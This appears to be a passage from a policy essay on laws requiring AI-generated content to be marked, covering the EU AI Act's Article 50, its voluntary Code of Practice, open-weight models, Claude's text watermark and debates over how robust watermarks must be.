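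A law that relies on watermarks can work well for routine labelling even if it works poorly against planned fraud, because most users probably never try to remove the mark. Suppose 1,000 people each post one AI image, 980 of them leave the mark alone, and it survives uploading 90 percent of the time. Platforms can then identify 882 of the images. The 20 people who remove the mark probably include many of those who mean to deceive.

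In the same example, 118 AI images reach viewers without a mark, and 98 of them come from people who did nothing to hide the images' origin. Viewers who assumed every unmarked image was a real photograph would be wrong about all 118. Becker raises a similar concern that visible labels can make unlabelled content seem authentic. SB 1000 no longer requires providers to offer visible labels.

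## The EU AI Act's duty to mark AI output

Unlike California's law, the EU's AI Act also covers text. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or AI-manipulated. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers based outside the EU must also comply if people use the output in the EU.

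The article does not specify a technique. Marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the exceptions to the duty, which does not apply if a system only assists with standard editing, if it doesn't substantially change the user's input, or if the law authorises its use to fight crime. The Commission's guidelines of July 2026 also exclude source code and very short character strings. The law firm Reed Smith adds that the final version excludes translations. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the guidelines are non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the article differently.

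### The separate duty to label

Article 50(4) requires deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, to disclose deepfakes. These are AI-made images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

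An honest deployer, such as a broadcaster, knows when it has made a deepfake and can put "AI" on the screen without a watermark or a detector. The provider's hidden mark isn't enough on its own, because the European Commission expects viewers to be able to notice the label without special tools. A watermark matters more when a deployer breaks the rule, since it could help an authority show that an unlabelled video came from an AI system.

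Someone who makes deepfakes for personal, non-professional purposes does not count as a deployer, so they have no duty to label them. The provider's mark may then be the only sign of AI that the Act requires.

### Dates and fines

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking, but gave deployers no extension.

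A provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. Jarovsky explains that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies and to those just above that size. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000.

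National authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, including the best-known chatbots. Older systems came under the duty only on 2 December, so authorities and courts have had little time to settle what it requires.

### What the Code requires

Most of the detail is in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which independent experts drafted with the AI Office's support. It starts from the view that no single technique currently meets all four of the Act's requirements for most content, so providers that sign it normally combine signed metadata with a hidden watermark.

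| Content | Signed metadata | Hidden watermark | Access to the watermark detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required | Required | Public, if the public may see the content |
| Text in a file such as a PDF | Required | Required, unless very short | Public, if the public may see the content |
| Plain text of 200 tokens or more | Not possible | Required | May be limited to verified experts |
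| Plain text under 200 tokens | Not possible | Not required | None needed |

Providers may also keep logs of their output or fingerprints (short descriptions of a file that help to recognise it later), but these are not enough on their own. A single layer of marking is enough for some closed physical products that keep their output on the device.

The exemption for short text reflects the statistical difficulty of detecting a watermark in few tokens. With the KGW watermark and a detection threshold of z = 4, a text of 1,000 tokens needs 564 green tokens, or 56 percent. A text of 200 tokens needs 129, or 64.5 percent, and one of 50 tokens needs 40, or 80 percent. The watermark therefore has to steer word choice more strongly in shorter texts. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said the length threshold for the exemption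 had been discussed with major providers. That threshold is about 150 words, so many social media posts and scam messages fall below it.

On robustness, Bontcheva and colleagues list three groups of ordinary changes that marking has to withstand as far as technically feasible:

- changes that leave everything in place, such as compression, added noise, screenshots and swapped words
- changes that shift the content, such as cropping, rotation, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back
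- copies made outside the computer, such as printing and scanning a picture or filming a screen

Under the Code, signatories must also assess how well their marks resist deliberate copying, removal and modification, measured by whether the detector can verify that nobody has tampered with a mark. This test suits forged or damaged marks, but it can't reveal a successful removal, which leaves no mark to verify. The Code also requires error rates, which are a better measure, but sets no maximum for them.

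Detectors must be free, but providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use. Regulators, journalists, researchers, schools and civil society groups always get free access. Because wide access also helps attackers, the Code encourages limits on the number of queries.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They could agree on a common way to send queries, run a shared detector, or add a public signpost to the content that shows which detector to use. Now, someone checking a picture that looks unmarked may have to try each company's detector in turn.

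### Drafts and signatories

The drafters softened several requirements between the first draft of December 2025 and the final version of 10 June 2026. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that the first draft required fingerprinting or logging "where necessary", while the final Code makes both optional. The second draft required a publicly readable watermark in audio, images and video, but such a watermark is now only one way of making detectors work together. The drafters also weakened the rules on model-level marking, but they added the 200-token threshold and tightened the interoperability rules in the final version.

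The Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, did so on 9 July. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, signing such a code does not create a presumption that the signatory is following the law. Reed Smith still expects signing to have practical benefits, because authorities will concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code and may reduce fines for those that do. Providers that do not sign have to show that their own methods are adequate.

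According to the European Commission, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers by 18 November 2026. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Amazon or Inflection, the other two companies that made the White House commitments of July 2023.

### Open-weight models

A provider can mark all output from its own servers, but it loses that control once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run the model. A user who runs the model also runs the software that picks each token, and can leave out any watermark that software would add.

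Under the guidelines, Reed Smith explains, Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems but not to open-source models that aren't complete systems. Whoever builds a system from such a model and supplies that system to others has the duty to mark its output. The Code only encourages developers to build watermarking into their models. Signatories must normally prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata, but for open-source releases they only have to describe keeping the metadata as good practice.

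WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation that works with video, had asked for more in its comments on the second draft. It proposed that developers add marks during training, that people who adapt a model preserve them where feasible, and that sites hosting models make sure the marks remain. It warned that without these measures, people who deliberately spread disinformation would face "zero friction".

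That is a serious gap, and a stronger watermark on commercial chatbots would not close it. The proposal would make misuse less convenient, but a mark in published weights would have to survive users' changes to those weights. The proposal would also need developers everywhere to cooperate, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers of open-weight models, had not signed the Code as of November.

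### Claude's text watermark

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of how it complies, *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The company says its chatbot Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024.

Suppose Claude is describing the weather and gives "overcast" a probability of 60 percent and "grey" 40 percent. Normally, a random number decides between them. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. Over many different sentences, "overcast" should still be chosen about 60 percent of the time, whereas KGW would raise the odds of whichever word was green. Someone with the key can later check whether the choices in a text match the key more often than they would by chance.

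Anthropic says it found no effect on quality in internal tests. It also cites a Google DeepMind experiment in which Gemini users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally.

Like other watermarks, this one carries little signal where the model has little choice in what to write, as in code. An essay that Claude only proofread may contain too few of its words for detection. The mark also can't show whether Claude wrote an essay or heavily edited it.

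Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, including many released before August 2026. Six of the older models may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to the EU.

Files such as PNG and JPEG images get signed metadata, which anyone can check with a free tool. Anthropic describes no hidden watermark for images, although the Code normally requires both signed metadata and a watermark for them. The text detector is open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, media and researchers, and to some business customers, so an ordinary reader can't check a suspicious article. The Code allows this restriction for plain text.

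Anthropic also warns that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can make the mark undetectable. The Code lists paraphrasing and repeated translation as ordinary changes. If Claude's watermark complies, that is partly because the Code requires robustness only as far as technically feasible.

### How much robustness the law can require

As with the White House commitments, "robust" cannot mean able to withstand every attacker if the 2023 theorem's assumptions hold, but it can still mean that a mark must survive ordinary handling. The words "as far as this is technically feasible" also favour this weaker reading.

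For text, however, the Code's list does not clearly separate ordinary handling from attack. A student who asks a second chatbot to reword an essay may want to improve its style or hide its origin, and the rewording damages the watermark equally in both cases. Earlier tests found that paraphrasing can leave detection close to random. A regulator who required text watermarks to survive paraphrasing could therefore be asking for more than current methods can deliver.

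The 2025 image test is a problem even for the modest reading. The watermark had survived heavy compression, but the decoder failed after a different edit that the Code's list of ordinary changes also covers. Surviving one change on the list is therefore little evidence of surviving another, and a provider has to test each of them.

The test does not show that the scheme would breach the Act. Article 50(2) requires output to be detectable as AI-generated, which needs only a yes-or-no answer, and Francati and colleagues gave no figures for that simpler check. Compliance under the Code also depends on all layers of marking together, so signed metadata could make up for a weak watermark.

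Both layers can fail at once, though, since metadata is easy to lose. Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, an independent expert's study for the Commission, gives its size as one reason. C2PA metadata often exceeds 10 kilobytes and can be larger than the content itself, and many hosting services strip out large blocks of metadata to save space. Fritz concludes that several techniques show promising robustness, but none is a complete solution in every context.

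Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, object that the AI Act sets no numerical thresholds for robustness and that no common test exists. Companies could then adopt a weak watermark and claim to comply, and nobody could prove them wrong. They propose a shared set of tests, independent audits and enforceable requirements.

To illustrate the problem, they tested SynthID-Text on five answers from a small Google model. The detector recognised four of the originals, but none of the five paraphrases or five summaries. This is weak evidence about how the method performs in commercial products, because the test used only five prompts and the signal was faint even in the original answers, which scored between 0.505 and 0.527 against a threshold of 0.52.

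Their legal argument is stronger than their experiment. The Code, published a year later, partly addresses it by naming the changes that a mark should withstand and requiring providers to measure error rates. There is also a reasonable case for leaving numbers out of the Act, since a threshold set in 2024 could soon be too lenient or impossible to meet. The phrase "state of the art" still constrains providers, because if one company's watermark survives cropping at a modest cost, a competitor will find it hard to argue that this isn't feasible.

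But such comparisons require common measurements, and for now the Code lets signatories use internal benchmarks. Suppose one provider detects 95 percent of its compressed images with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, and another detects 99 percent with a rate of 5 percent. The second detector finds more of the marked images but raises 50 times as many false alarms, and the two companies may have compressed their images by different amounts. A regulator couldn't tell from these results which watermark is more robust.

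The feasibility clause therefore resolves the objection that the law demands the impossible, but it doesn't define what providers must achieve. Under the Code, the AI Office is expected to endorse common benchmarks. To be useful, these would have to specify the strength of each edit, the length of the texts and the highest acceptable false positive rate.
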